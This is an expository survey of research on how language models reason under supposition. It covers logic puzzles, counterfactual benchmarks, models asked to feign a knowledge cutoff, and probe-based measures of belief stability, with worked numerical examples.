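- Greeny says that Pinky is a knave.
- Bluey says that he is a knight.
- Pinky says that Greeny is a knight and Bluey is a knave.

Suppose that Pinky is a knight. Then Pinky's statement is true, so Greeny is a knight and also tells the truth. But Greeny says that Pinky is a knave, which contradicts the supposition, so Pinky must be a knave. Greeny's statement is therefore true, and Greeny is a knight. Since Pinky's statement is false but its claim about Greeny is true, its claim about Bluey must be false, so Bluey is a knight too.

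The supposition here is indicative, because the question is what Pinky actually is. If P_i means that character i is a knight and Q_i is what that character says, then for each i the solution must make P_i and Q_i either both true or both false.

Mondorf and Plank built TruthQuest, a set of 2,400 such puzzles with three to six characters, and tested six open models on it. An answer counted only if it identified every character correctly. On the simplest type of statement, Llama 3 70B solved 29% of the three-character puzzles and 10% of the six-character ones, compared with 13% and 2% for guessing. With eight worked examples, it solved 60% and 20%. The other models mostly scored close to guessing. Replacing "knight" and "knave" with made-up words made little difference, so the vocabulary did not cause the difficulty. Students checked some of the reasoning by hand and found that the strongest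 model mainly made mistakes when working out what follows if a statement is false.

Models since trained to reason step by step would probably do much better, but a high score would now mean less because these puzzles are also used for training. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes a set of 80,000 training puzzles. A correct answer also doesn't prove that a model supposed anything, since it could check all eight combinations of three characters one by one. *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this by instructing models to start from an assumption about one character and trace its consequences. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) uses puzzles with up to eight characters, for which a logic program can check each deduction as well as the final answer.

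### Harder what-if questions

Newer tests use suppositions with no single correct answer. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) collected 220 questions such as "What if smartphones had never been widely adopted?" from forums and question sites, and gave them to six models. Someone might reasonably predict a slower spread of mobile internet, better pocket computers, or different ways of arranging to meet, so Wang and colleagues score how an answer gets from the supposition to its consequences.

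GPT-5.4 scores each answer on two equally weighted parts. For the causal part, it splits the answer into claims, identifies the causal links between them, and calculates the share of those links that the text clearly supports. For the other part, it rates the answer against a list of requirements written for that question, such as staying true to the premise and covering the main mechanisms.

GPT-5.5 came first with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1. The lowest score was 52.0. In the causal part, all six models did better on science and technology than on history and society. One typical failure is premise drift, in which an answer returns to the real world partway through, for instance by mentioning an app that could not exist without smartphones.

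GPT-5.4 draws the arrows and then checks them against the same text, so an unsupported arrow may be a mistake in the drawing rather than in the reasoning. An answer also gets full marks for a causal link that it states clearly, even if no such link exists. A score of 64.6 therefore does not mean that about a third of the reasoning was wrong. The ranking is also open to doubt, because the judge comes from the same company as the winner. The results are better evidence that current models' accounts have gaps than of how large those gaps are.

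Other researchers break subjunctive supposition into steps to study what it demands. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) distinguishes understanding that a question changes the state of the world from working out the consequences. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, add an earlier step, inferring the unobserved circumstances of the actual case. They use the equation y = βx + u, where u stands for everything besides x that affects y. If β is 2 and one case had x = 3 and y = 7, then u must have been 1. If x had been 5 in that same case, y would have been 2 × 5 + 1 = 11. For a new case with x = 5, where u is unknown but averages zero, the best prediction is 10.

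Miller and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on sequences of such cases. The networks learned to answer the counterfactual question almost as accurately as possible, even when they first had to infer β from the examples. When the researchers removed the attention layers, the networks failed. These results show that the architecture can learn to hold the circumstances of a case fixed while changing one thing, but a model trained on ordinary text may not do so when someone asks about smartphones.

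### A missing comparison

No study seems to have put the same supposition to a language model in both the indicative and the subjunctive and checked whether its credences differ as they should. Orth and colleagues test indicative suppositions, while Li, Yu and Ettinger, as well as Wang and colleagues, test subjunctive ones. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares two kinds of indicative conditional: ordinary ones, such as "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you $50", and ones like "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven", where the pizza is there whether or not you're hungry.

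The pharmacy sign would make a simple test. A model would read that the staff work the sign by hand, along with the probability of each combination of sign and pharmacy, such as 0.3 that the sign is lit and the pharmacy is open. In separate conversations, it would then estimate how likely the pharmacy is to be open if the sign is lit, and how likely it would be if a passer-by had switched the sign on. A model that answers 0.75 both times is treating both suppositions as evidence that the pharmacy is open.

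The test should include many cases in which the two answers differ and some in which they agree, so that a model can't pass by always giving a lower number for "would". The test also needs careful wording, because readers do not always follow the grammar. According to *In Defence of the Material Conditional* (2026), people find "If unicorns exist, then 2 + 2 = 4" odd because they slip into imagining a world with unicorns. Li, Yu and Ettinger point out that a Chinese conditional can mean either "if it rains today" or "if it had rained today".

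### Supposing that one knows less

A user can also ask a model to suppose that it lacks some of its knowledge. Forecasting researchers do this to test how well a model predicts events without having to wait for the results. They ask about past events and tell the model to ignore everything that happened after a certain date.

Conditioning adds information and cannot remove it, so it cannot recover the credence someone had before learning that a claim was true. Someone who knows who won an election has a credence of 1 in that result, whether her earlier credence was 0.2 or 0.9. To recover the earlier figure, she has to reconstruct what she would have thought given the evidence available at the time.

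*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do this. Nine models were given about 470 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Some were about events that all the models could have learned about in training, and others were about events after all their training data ended. The models had to answer using only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. If they had succeeded, they should have done equally well on both sets, assuming the sets were equally hard.

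The instruction removed only 48% of the difference in Brier scores. It removed 91% for business questions but 33% for politics and international affairs, perhaps because election outcomes appear in training texts far more often than companies' quarterly figures. When asked whether any country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 1 and cited ratifications by the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments.

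A check of the models' written reasoning found such open references to later events in fewer than 2% of cases, but the advantage on past questions persisted. The three models trained specifically for reasoning referred to later events slightly less often than the other six, yet their advantage was larger, 0.097 compared with 0.067 when all of them reasoned before answering. Reading a model's reasoning is therefore not a reliable way to tell whether it has set its knowledge aside.

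The size of the leak is less certain than its existence. Human forecasters found the two sets about equally hard, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243, but they made their forecasts when each question opened. A model that followed the instruction would forecast from the start of 2023, when events in 2025 were harder to foresee than events in 2023. This could explain some of the remaining difference.

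A comparison between two models avoids the problem. DeepSeek-V3.2's training data reportedly ends after the last three months of 2024, and GPT-5.1's reportedly ends before them. On questions about those months, DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. GPT-5.1 did slightly better on events that neither model could know about, so the most plausible explanation for DeepSeek's lead on the 2024 questions is that it knew the outcomes.

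### Wording, reasoning and leaks

*Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that models leaked more information from after the cutoff when told "Assume today is May 1, 2009" than when told "Use only information available before May 1, 2009". They also leaked more when the instruction came after the question than before it. The paper concludes that models respond to the surface of the prompt and have no stable notion of a cutoff.

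But the two instructions may not be equivalent suppositions. "Assume today is May 1, 2009" changes the date but leaves open what the model is supposed to know, whereas the other instruction is explicitly about knowledge. If a model reads the assumption as indicative, it has no reason to discard facts it is certain of, even if they don't fit the date. This reading would not explain why placing the instruction first has an effect, and that effect looks more like a real weakness.

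Reasoning step by step can make models worse at answering as if it were an earlier date. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, used multiple-choice questions whose answers depend indirectly on events after the cutoff. The table shows how often three models chose the answer that was right for the earlier date.

| Model | Cutoff instruction alone | With step-by-step reasoning | With the cutoff restated first |
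|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.0% | 32.6% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4o | 50.5% | 25.1% | 64.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.6% | 61.2% | 68.4% |

Asai and colleagues suspect that reasoning leads a model to recall relevant facts, including some from after its cutoff, which then influence the answer. Having the model restate its cutoff in a single sentence has the opposite effect. Step-by-step reasoning helped GPT-4o and Llama on direct questions about changes in the world, so it seems to do harm mainly when the forbidden fact is only indirectly connected to the question.

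They also asked Llama about 900 historical events, with cutoffs from zero to nine years before each one. They told the model to ignore everything after the cutoff, so it should have denied that an event of that name had ever occurred. It did so 72% of the time with the plain instruction and 90% of the time when it first restated the cutoff and recalled a relevant fact from before it. But because "no" was always the right answer, a model that denied every event whenever the prompt mentioned a cutoff would have scored 100%. The test should also include events from before the cutoff, which the model should affirm.

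Training helps more than wording. Ding and colleagues trained two Qwen 2.5 models to judge whether an answer contains anything that nobody could have known at a given date, and to explain why. Leakage in the models' own answers then fell by an average of 42 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 38 for the 14-billion-parameter one. For questions about a single event, however, an answer counts as a leak if it gives the outcome that later occurred, so a correct forecast also counts as one.

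Even a model that really lacks the later knowledge can get it from its tools. *FutureSim* (2026), a simulation in which models forecast events day by day, initially limited web searches by date, but later information still came through in articles that publishers had updated and in the order of the search results. It then replaced the web with a stored archive of news articles and released each day's articles only when the simulation reached that day.

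## What happens to settled beliefs when unverified statements are treated as true

Supposing that an invented city lies in an invented country gives a person no reason to doubt that Riga is in Latvia, whether the supposition is indicative or subjunctive. Dies and colleagues tested whether language models are equally steady. Their framework, P-StaT (Perturbation Stability of Truth), counts how many true statements a model stops accepting when the experimenters treat made-up statements as true. The July 2026 version covers 21 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with roughly 3 to 72 billion parameters.

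### Familiar and unfamiliar inventions

P-StaT compares two kinds of Neither statement: synthetic ones, such as the one about Norminsk, and fictional ones, whose names a model has probably read about. Dies and colleagues collected the fictional names for the same three domains:

- The cities come from lists of fictional places in books, films, radio, television, comics and games.
- The drugs and diseases come from two websites and *The Thackery T. Lambshead Pocket Guide to Eccentric & Discredited Diseases*. A statement pairs a drug with a disease that it treats in the fictional source.
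- The words come from Gobblefunk, Roald Dahl's playful vocabulary, and from Dothraki and Na'vi, the constructed languages of *Game of Thrones* and *Avatar*.

They left out any fictional word that also exists in a natural language. A label records whether each statement is true within its story.

Many of the fictional city statements pair an invented place with a real one, though. For example, Quahog, the town in the cartoon *Family Guy*, is paired with Rhode Island. The synthetic city statements contain no real places, so real names could account for some of the difference between the two kinds.

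To check familiarity, Dies and colleagues measured the average probability that each model gave to the last name in a statement. For cities, this was 0.15 to 0.20 for fictional statements, about 0.02 for synthetic ones and 0.14 to 0.28 for true ones. For drugs, it was below 0.10 for fictional statements in every model, much closer to the synthetic statements than to the true ones, for which it was at least 0.28. The term "familiar" therefore fits the fictional cities better than the fictional diseases.

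### Counting retractions and expansions

A retraction is a true statement that a model accepted before the change but not after it, and an expansion is one that it accepts only after the change. Suppose a model accepts eight of ten true statements about cities. After the change, it accepts five of those eight and both of the others, which makes three retractions and two expansions. The retraction rate is 3/8, or 37.5%, although the number of accepted statements has only fallen from eight to seven.

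Dies and colleagues treat invented statements as true in two ways. In the behavioural method, they prompt a model with a statement and three lettered options, and use the probabilities of the letters to tell whether it treats the statement as true. They then ask the same question after a list of 100 synthetic or fictional statements.

The other method uses the three-class probe's training procedure to train a probe that separates true statements from all others. At first, the synthetic and fictional statements count as not true. Dies and colleagues then relabel one kind as true, retrain the probe, and classify the same held-out true statements again.

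### Answers after a list of invented statements

With prompts, retraction rates often exceeded 50% and were generally higher after synthetic lists than after fictional ones. The conditions ranked in largely the same order when the lists had 50 or 20 statements.

The January 2026 version covered 16 models with up to about 15 billion parameters, and its highest figure was 36.3%, for city statements after a synthetic list. That figure is a share of all true statements, including those the models had not accepted to begin with. As a share of the accepted statements, the same count is 59%. The higher figures in July therefore do not necessarily mean that the larger set of models was less stable.

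The table uses the January counts. The retraction rate is a share of the true statements that the models accepted at first, and the expansion rate is a share of those they did not.

| Domain | List before the question | Retraction rate | Expansion rate | All answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Synthetic | 59% | 15% | 42% |
| Cities | Fictional | 43% | 30% | 38% |
| Drugs | Synthetic | 66% | 13% | 35% |
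| Drugs | Fictional | 60% | 30% | 42% |
| Words | Synthetic | 53% | 28% | 38% |
| Words | Fictional | 45% | 27% | 34% |

When lists contained only statements that are true in their stories, retraction rates were within three points of those for all fictional statements. Whether a claim about Quahog was true in the cartoon evidently had little effect on the models.

Synthetic lists caused more retractions in every domain, but for drugs the fictional lists changed more answers overall because they caused so many expansions. One possible explanation for these differences is that the lists change a model's threshold for calling any statement true. If a list of unrecognisable names raises that threshold, the model will retract more statements and add fewer, even if its assessment of each statement stays the same.

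If a single model changed only in how cautious it was, it would produce only retractions or only expansions. Pooled results from 16 models could still show both, if some became more cautious and others less. The January results suggest this may have happened, since base models, which have had no training for conversation, tended towards expansions and chat models towards retractions. False statements would help to test this explanation, because a less cautious model should also accept more of them, but retractions and expansions count only true statements.

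Some answers would change after any long list. A control list therefore uses true statements from other domains and is equally long and equally irrelevant to the question. Only retractions beyond the level seen with the control list can be attributed to the invented content.

### New labels for the same network

The table shows the share of accepted true statements that the retrained probe rejected, calculated from the counts for all 21 models. The probe gave much lower rates in July. The July version has two sets of synthetic statements. For the last row, Dies and colleagues labelled random numbers as true. These numbers had the same averages and spread as real activations but did not come from any sentence.

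| What the probe learned to call true | Cities | Drugs | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic statements (two sets) | 0.8% and 0.9% | 3.0% and 3.1% | 5.1% and 5.7% |
| All fictional statements | 2.2% | 1.9% | 5.1% |
| Fictional statements true in their story | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.9% |
| Random numbers | 1.9% | 3.1% | 4.8% |

Synthetic statements caused fewer retractions than fictional ones for cities, more for drugs and about as many for words. The random numbers caused more retractions than the synthetic statements for cities, and about as many for drugs and words. These figures show no clear effect specific to unfamiliar content.

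The effect was much larger in January. When the probe was trained to label synthetic definitions as true, it rejected 47% of the true definitions it had previously accepted, compared with 6% for fictional definitions and 4% for random numbers. The five models added since then can't explain the fall, because 16 models produced 3,233 retractions in this condition in January, while 21 models produced at most 586 with either synthetic set in July. The cause may be the synthetic statements or the details of the probe's training, and a result that depends so heavily on such choices is weak evidence about the models.

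There is a more basic reason for caution. Retraining a probe changes the classifier and leaves the model exactly as it was. A simplified example with a mean-difference probe shows how a retraction can arise. Suppose that each statement has only two activations and that there are equal numbers of true, false and invented statements, with these averages:

- true: (2, 0)
- false: (−2, 0)
- invented: (0, 6)

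If the invented statements count as not true, the not-true group has an average of (−1, 3). The direction from there to the true average is (3, −3), and a true statement at (1.5, −1) scores 10.5, which puts it on the true side. If the invented statements count as true, the true average becomes (1, 3), the not-true average becomes (−2, 0), and the direction becomes (3, 3). The same statement then scores −1.5, so it becomes a retraction even though its position hasn't changed.

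Dies and colleagues make a similar point about the mean-difference probe. Labelling random numbers as true made the probe reject 40% of the city statements it had accepted, 54% of the drug statements and 79% of the definitions. They attribute this to the probe's sensitivity rather than to instability in the models, and prefer the three-class method because it is steadier. The three-class method is probably the better tool, but its retractions also occur because its boundary moves, while the activations do not change.

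The probes can show how a network arranges statements. In the January version, Dies and colleagues measured how far one group of activations would have to move to match another. Synthetic statements lay close to true and false ones, while fictional statements formed a separate group in 14 of the 16 models. Relabelling a group that lies among the true and false statements may force the probe's boundary through a crowded area, whereas relabelling a distant group can

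 disturb the boundary less. This could explain why synthetic statements had the larger effect in January, even if no belief had become less stable.

### Familiarity as the explanation

Dies and colleagues explain their results by epistemic familiarity, or how much a model has learned about the things a statement describes. In their account, a model trained on text about Quahog can distinguish it from real places. The model has learned nothing about Norminsk, so treating the claim about Norminsk as true makes the boundary between true and untrue statements less clear. In January, they wrote that familiarity "governs" stability, but in the July version they claim only that the two are associated. The design can't support a stronger claim, because familiar and unfamiliar statements also differ in their use of real names.

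The prompt results partly support the explanation. Models could predict the final name much more easily in statements about fictional cities than in those about synthetic ones, and the gap in retraction rates was also widest for cities, at 17 percentage points. Both differences were smaller for drugs. Definitions fit the explanation less well, because the difference in familiarity between fictional and synthetic words was about as large as it was for cities, but the gap in retraction rates was less than half as wide.

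The two methods also give different results about which models are unstable. In January, base models tended to retract more with the probe, and chat models retracted more with prompts. If one kind of stability explained both results, both methods should have found the same models unstable.

### Which beliefs gave way

The July version adds an analysis of the retracted statements. For each model and domain, a program grouped these statements by how similar their activations were. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic, then compared each group with nearby statements that the model being studied had continued to accept, and suggested how they differed. Dies and colleagues merged similar descriptions by hand. The table gives some of the recurring themes.

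| Theme | Examples | Models in which it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Rare or archaic words | "nard", "rooftree" | 19 |
| Technical terms | "pseudomonas", a genus of bacteria | 18 |
| Treatments that are nearly right | morphine for colic | 12 |
| Ambiguous proper names | "Johnson" as a lexicographer | 10 |
| Experimental drugs | XL999, ABT-888 | 7 |
| Ambiguous city names | Lima in Ohio | 7 |

These are mostly claims that a small model might never have been sure of. Someone who thinks first of Lima, Peru, may hesitate over "The city of Lima is in Ohio", and a small push could change her answer. The models may have been similarly unsure. Before they saw any list, the 16 models in the January version accepted 61% of the true city statements and only about 40% of the true statements about drugs and words. Many of the beliefs they later retracted may have been barely above the threshold for acceptance,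 which would be less worrying than the loss of settled beliefs.

The themes are suggestive at best. The table counts the models in which each theme appeared, not how much more likely models are to retract a statement with a rare word than one with a common word. Claude's instructions were also to look for patterns in the nouns and not to dwell on the sentence template, so the analysis could easily have missed it if models retracted negated statements, such as "Riga is not located in Peru", more often than affirmative ones.

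P-StaT also judges a belief by a single answer at the start, and even repeated answers can be a poor guide to how settled the belief is. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) reports that a model gave the same answer to a factual question every time, but its accuracy on that question fell to 33.8% when the context contained misleading material. Measuring the model's credence first would help, but *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that two beliefs with the same credence can still differ in how much new information they survive.

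### What a model may make of the list

The prompts test a model's reaction to a list, and a list of invented statements is not an instruction to suppose them. A person who received 100 sentences about places like Norminsk and then a question about Riga would wonder what was going on, and might reasonably arrive at several different answers:

- She may think she has entered a fictional world, where Riga need not be in Latvia. Rejecting the real-world fact, or declining to judge it, then makes sense.
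- She may suspect a trick. If 100 claims in a row seem to be made up, the next one from the same source is more likely to be made up too. This is good evidence against an obscure claim about ptomaine, but it should barely affect her view of Riga.
- She may think the question is whether the statement follows from the list. It does not, so "not true" or "neither" is a fair answer.

Each of these readings could produce a retraction in a model that still represents Riga as a city in Latvia. A fictional list might produce fewer retractions simply because a model recognises cartoons and novels and treats them as irrelevant to the question.

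There is evidence from related experiments that models misread the task. Earlier studies found that models often fail to acknowledge that a user holds a belief when the belief is false. *Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?* tested nine models with 18 wordings for expressing a belief, and found that this weakness shrank or disappeared with some wordings. The models tended to check whether the claim was true when the question was what the user believed. In P-StaT, models may make the opposite mistake and consider what the list supports when the question is about the world.

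Changing the introduction to the list would separate these possibilities. The same 100 statements could follow "Suppose that the following are true", "The following lines come from a novel" or "Someone made up the following statements", and the final question would always be about the real world. If a model rejects a fact about Riga only when the list has no introduction, it has probably misunderstood the task. If it still rejects the fact when the introduction says that someone made up the statements, but accepts it after an equally long list of true ones, the invented content itself is affecting the answer when it should not.

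## How well a belief survives conditioning on other claims

P-StaT counts how many true statements a model stops accepting after one change of context. Another way to measure stability is to take a single belief and count how many other claims it survives conditioning on. This idea comes from philosophical work on how plain belief, which someone either has or lacks, relates to credence.

### Belief as high credence

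According to the Lockean thesis, someone believes a claim if and only if her credence in it is above a threshold, which is usually at least a half. *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States* names two well-known drawbacks of the thesis. It allows someone to believe two claims without believing that both are true, and it allows her beliefs to contradict one another.

A lottery shows both problems. Suppose exactly one of 100 equally likely tickets will win, and the threshold for belief is 0.95. A player has a credence of 0.99 that any given ticket will lose, so she believes that each one will lose. But she is certain that one of them will win, so her beliefs cannot all be true. A threshold of 0.995 would solve the problem for this lottery, but not for one with 1,000 tickets.

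### Leitgeb's stability condition

The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb (2017), in *The stability of belief*, defends a theory that avoids these contradictions. As Staffel explains, he wants to keep the Lockean thesis and the rules of probability while also requiring beliefs to be consistent and to include whatever follows from them jointly. His solution is to require more of a belief than a high credence. A belief P is stable if

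Pr(P | x) > t for every x that the person does not disbelieve,

where t is the threshold and disbelieving x means believing that x is false.

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.90 that her keys are in the car, 0.06 that they are at the office and 0.04 that they are on the train. She believes they are in the car and disbelieves that they are anywhere else. She does not disbelieve that they are in the car or at the office, and given that claim, her credence in the car rises to 0.90 / 0.96, or about 0.94. No claim she leaves open lowers it below 0.90, so the belief is stable for any threshold below 0.90. The claim that the keys are not in the car would lower it to 0, but she disbelieves that claim, so it doesn't count. If it did, only certain beliefs could be stable.

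The belief that ticket 1 will lose is not stable. The player's credence in it falls from 0.99 to 0.5 given that either ticket 1 or ticket 2 will win. She could rule out this case by believing that neither ticket will win, but the same problem then arises with ticket 3, and so on. To rule out every such case, she would have to believe that all the tickets will lose. On Leitgeb's theory, she should therefore suspend judgement on every ticket.

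This seems very cautious for a claim with a credence of 0.99. Douven and Rott report that Rott criticised the theory in 2017 as too sceptical and argued that a similar theory by Lin and Kelly does much better. He compared the theories by calculating how likely each is to yield informative beliefs when credences are chosen at random.

### Graded belief stability

Under Leitgeb's condition, a belief that fails for one x is as unstable as a belief that fails for a thousand. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) count the failures instead. They define the graded stability of a belief P as

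γ(P) = (number of claims x with Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of claims x),

where x ranges over all the claims, other than P, that the model does not disbelieve.

The experiments use the three-class probe and the statements about cities, drugs and words that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad developed. A statement counts as a belief if the probe gives "true" the highest probability, and as a suspended judgement if "neither" gets the highest, although a "neither" result may only reflect unfamiliar names. Either kind of statement can serve as x.

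The threshold t is the lowest probability of "true" among the model's beliefs in that domain. It ranges from 0.357 to 0.557. In 20 of the 36 combinations of model and domain, it is below one half, which is lower than the Lockean thesis usually allows. Because t depends on a single borderline belief, it could fall if the probe classified one more doubtful statement as true. Every other belief could then look more stable without having changed.

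To estimate Pr(P | x), Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad give the model the sentence "Given x, P." and apply a new three-class probe, trained on sentences of this form. The estimate is the probability that this probe gives to "true". Suppose P is "Oslo is located in Norway", the threshold is 0.50, and the probe gives these made-up results:

| Claim x | Estimate for "Given x, P" | Above 0.50? |
|---|---|---|
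| Surat is located in India. | 0.93 | Yes |
| Oslo is not located in Peru. | 0.90 | Yes |
| Riga is located in Latvia. | 0.88 | Yes |
| The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates. | 0.48 | No |
| Oslo is located in Sweden. | 0.10 | No |

The belief survives three of the five claims, so γ is 3/5. The last claim appears in the list only if the probe failed to classify it as false. It conflicts with P, so it should lower the estimate. The claim about Norminsk is unrelated to Oslo, yet it lowers the estimate just as much.

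Most of the claims in the experiment, like the one about Norminsk, are irrelevant to the belief being tested. The dataset has about 5,500 true and false statements about 1,400 cities, or roughly four per city. Each belief about a city is tested against about 1,200 claims. At most a handful of these concern the same city, and nearly half concern invented places. If the credences are coherent, conditioning on an irrelevant claim doesn't change the belief, so γ should be close to 1 for almost every belief. A lower score mostly measures how much unrelated sentences disturb the probe's reading.

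### Conditionals with three truth values

The new probe needs training sentences with labels, so there has to be a rule for when "Given x, P" is true. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad use a truth table that goes back to the logicians William Cooper and John Cantwell:

| | P is true | P is neither | P is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| x is true | True | Neither | False |
| x is neither | True | Neither | False |
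| x is false | Neither | Neither | Neither |

In the Cooper-Cantwell table, the conditional "if x, then P" has the same value as P when x is true or when x is neither true nor false. When x is false, the conditional is neither true nor false, much as a bet on P that depends on x is off if x turns out to be false. In de Finetti's older table, the conditional is also neither when x is neither. That would make every conditional that supposes something about Norminsk neither true nor false, whereas the Cooper-Cantwell table lets a model keep its belief about Oslo while it supposes something about Norminsk.

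The training set contains 6,750 conditionals, divided equally among the nine combinations in the table. Each label depends only on the truth values of the two statements, not on whether x is evidence for P. "Given Surat is located in India, Riga is located in Latvia" is therefore labelled true, although Surat's location is not evidence about Riga's. The probe learns to recognise that P is true and x is not false, but it gets no examples of one claim making another more or less likely.

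### An irrelevant claim can count against a belief

Even if the probe works perfectly, its estimate is not a conditional probability. Suppose P is true with a probability of 0.8 and false with a probability of 0.2, x is false with a probability of 0.3, and the two are independent. By the truth table, the conditional is

- true with a probability of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56,
- false with a probability of 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14,
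- neither with a probability of 0.3.

Because x is irrelevant, Pr(P | x) should stay at 0.8. But the estimate is 0.56, because the chance that x is false lowers it. In this experiment, 0.56 would just pass, since the highest threshold was 0.557. If the probability that x is false were 0.4, the estimate would be 0.48, which is below the threshold for cities in 10 of the 12 models. A claim this doubtful can still be used as x if "true" or "neither" gets a higher probability than "false".

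In the pharmacy example, the conditional probability was 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75, but the estimate leaves out the division and gives 0.3. When both claims can only be true or false, this estimate is the probability that both are true, so evidence for a belief can never raise the estimate above the belief's unconditional probability.

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their estimate is not the standard probability of a three-valued conditional. They leave out the division on purpose, so that a shift from "true" to "neither" counts against the belief. This makes sense when P itself becomes doubtful, but the estimate cannot distinguish doubt about P from doubt about x.

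Their second estimator includes the division. A probe reads the sentence "x and P" and gives a probability to each of the nine combinations of truth values. The conditional probability is then

Pr(P | x) = (TT + NT) / (TT + NT + TF + NF),

where the first letter is the value of x and the second is the value of P. In the example above, this is 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.14) = 0.8, so an irrelevant x no longer counts against P.

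But the second estimator can be too lenient. Suppose P has a 0.40 probability of being true, 0.25 of being false and 0.35 of being neither, and the threshold is also 0.40. For any x independent of P, the estimate is 0.40 / 0.65, or about 0.62. Even a belief right at the threshold passes easily, because the estimate excludes the "neither" cases but the threshold doesn't. This may be why almost all the scores from this estimator are close to 1. Dividing the threshold by the combined probability of true and false would make the comparison fairer.

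The two estimators still rank beliefs similarly, with median correlations of 0.78 for cities, 0.81 for drugs and 0.71 for words. A further weakness of the second is that "x and P" and "P and x" give different results although they mean the same thing.

### Coherence of the estimates

The truth table also limits which probabilities can go together. Write T, F and N for the probabilities of true, false and neither. The estimates for P, x and "Given x, P" are coherent if and only if they meet four constraints:

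- T(P | x) ≤ T(P), because the conditional is true only when P is true.
- F(P | x) ≤ F(P), because it is false only when P is false.
- F(x) ≤ N(P | x), because it is neither whenever x is false.
- N(P | x) ≤ N(P) + F(x), because it is neither only when P is neither or x is false.

The probabilities in the first example (0.56, 0.14 and 0.3) meet all four constraints, so the problem with irrelevant claims is not a sign of incoherence. Full coherence would make the problem worse, because under the first constraint no claim could raise the estimate for a belief above T(P). For the weakest belief, T(P) is the threshold, so no estimate could exceed the threshold and the belief's stability would be exactly 0. In the measurements, supposing another claim raised the estimate above T(P) in only 2% to 13% of pairs.

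Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad checked the constraints on nearly 30 million pairs from 12 chat models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. In every combination of model and domain, at most 0.21% of the pairs met all four constraints. The violations are less serious than this rate suggests, because when the probe is almost certain that P is true, F(P) is close to zero, and even a tiny probability that the conditional is false breaks the second constraint.

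They therefore also measured how far the nine probabilities for each pair would have to move to become coherent. The distance is the square root of the average squared change:

d = √[(sum of the nine squared changes) / 9].

The median distance across models was 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for drugs and 0.062 for words. These are small, but the average can hide larger changes in individual probabilities. If only two of the nine probabilities have to change, and by equal amounts, a distance of 0.062 means each changes by about 0.13.

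Small distances are also only weak evidence that the probe has captured how two claims relate. In most pairs, the probe assigns a high probability to P being true and a low probability to x being false, so a conditional with a high probability of "true" would be nearly coherent no matter which two claims it joined. Shuffling the conditional estimates among the pairs and repeating the calculation would show how small the distance is by default.

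Credences can be coherent within every pair of claims but incoherent across the whole set. Suppose three claims are mutually exclusive and each has a credence of 0.5. Any two of them are coherent, because their credences add up to 1, but all three add up to 1.5. A search for Dutch books over the whole set would find this conflict, but testing each pair separately would miss it.

### Stability across 12 models

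There would be little reason to measure stability if it followed from credence, so Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad fitted a smooth curve that predicts a belief's stability from its credence, T(P), and tested it on beliefs they had not used for fitting. The table shows the median share of the variation in stability that the curve explained, along with typical stability.

| Domain | Variation explained by credence | Typical stability |
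|---|---|---|
| Cities | 46% | 0.88 |
| Drugs | 39% | 0.71 |
| Words | 47% | 0.74 |

More than half of the variation thus has a source other than credence, and it is not just noise. The differences that remain after subtracting what credence predicts were positively correlated in 99% of comparisons between two models, with median correlations of 0.23 for cities, 0.30 for drugs and 0.31 for words. Different models therefore tend to have unusually fragile beliefs about the same statements. But all the models received the same sentences and the same kind of probe, so awkward wording or a rare name could produce this agreement without any shared structure of belief.

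Beliefs about cities had the highest median stability in 11 of the 12 models. In the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, beliefs about words were the most stable. Thresholds were generally lower for words than for cities, which should have made beliefs about words look more stable, so the thresholds do not explain why words scored lower. The mix of claims may explain part of the difference. About 60% of the claims used to test beliefs about words contain invented words, compared with nearly half for cities, though only about a third for drugs.

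Neither parameter count nor layer count consistently predicted stability. In 28 of 36 comparisons, chat models had more stable beliefs than the base models they came from. The ranking of the domains depends partly on the method, because the differences between them shrink with the second estimator.

### Whether less stable beliefs give way under challenge

All of these results come from probes, so Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad also tested whether stability predicts models' answers. For each model and domain, they paired more stable beliefs with less stable ones of almost equal credence. The model judged each statement true or false, then answered again after each of three challenges, such as "I'm not convinced. Can you think it over one more time?" They used the same challenges in the same order for both beliefs in a pair.

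They measured how much the model's support for its first answer moved:

M = (|u₁ − u₀| + |u₂ − u₁| + |u₃ − u₂|) / 3,

where u₀ is the probability of that answer at the start and u₁ to u₃ are its probabilities after each challenge. If the probability goes from 0.95 to 0.80, then to 0.90 and 0.85, M is (0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05) / 3 = 0.10. But if it rises from 0.60 to 0.75, 0.90 and 0.95, M is about 0.12. A model that becomes steadily more confident can therefore count as less steady than one that wavers.

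The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and domain. If stability made no difference, we would expect about 18. The effects were small, though, with medians of 0.011 for cities, 0.026 for drugs and 0.022 for words. The 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in only 11 combinations, entirely below zero in one, and included zero in the other 24.

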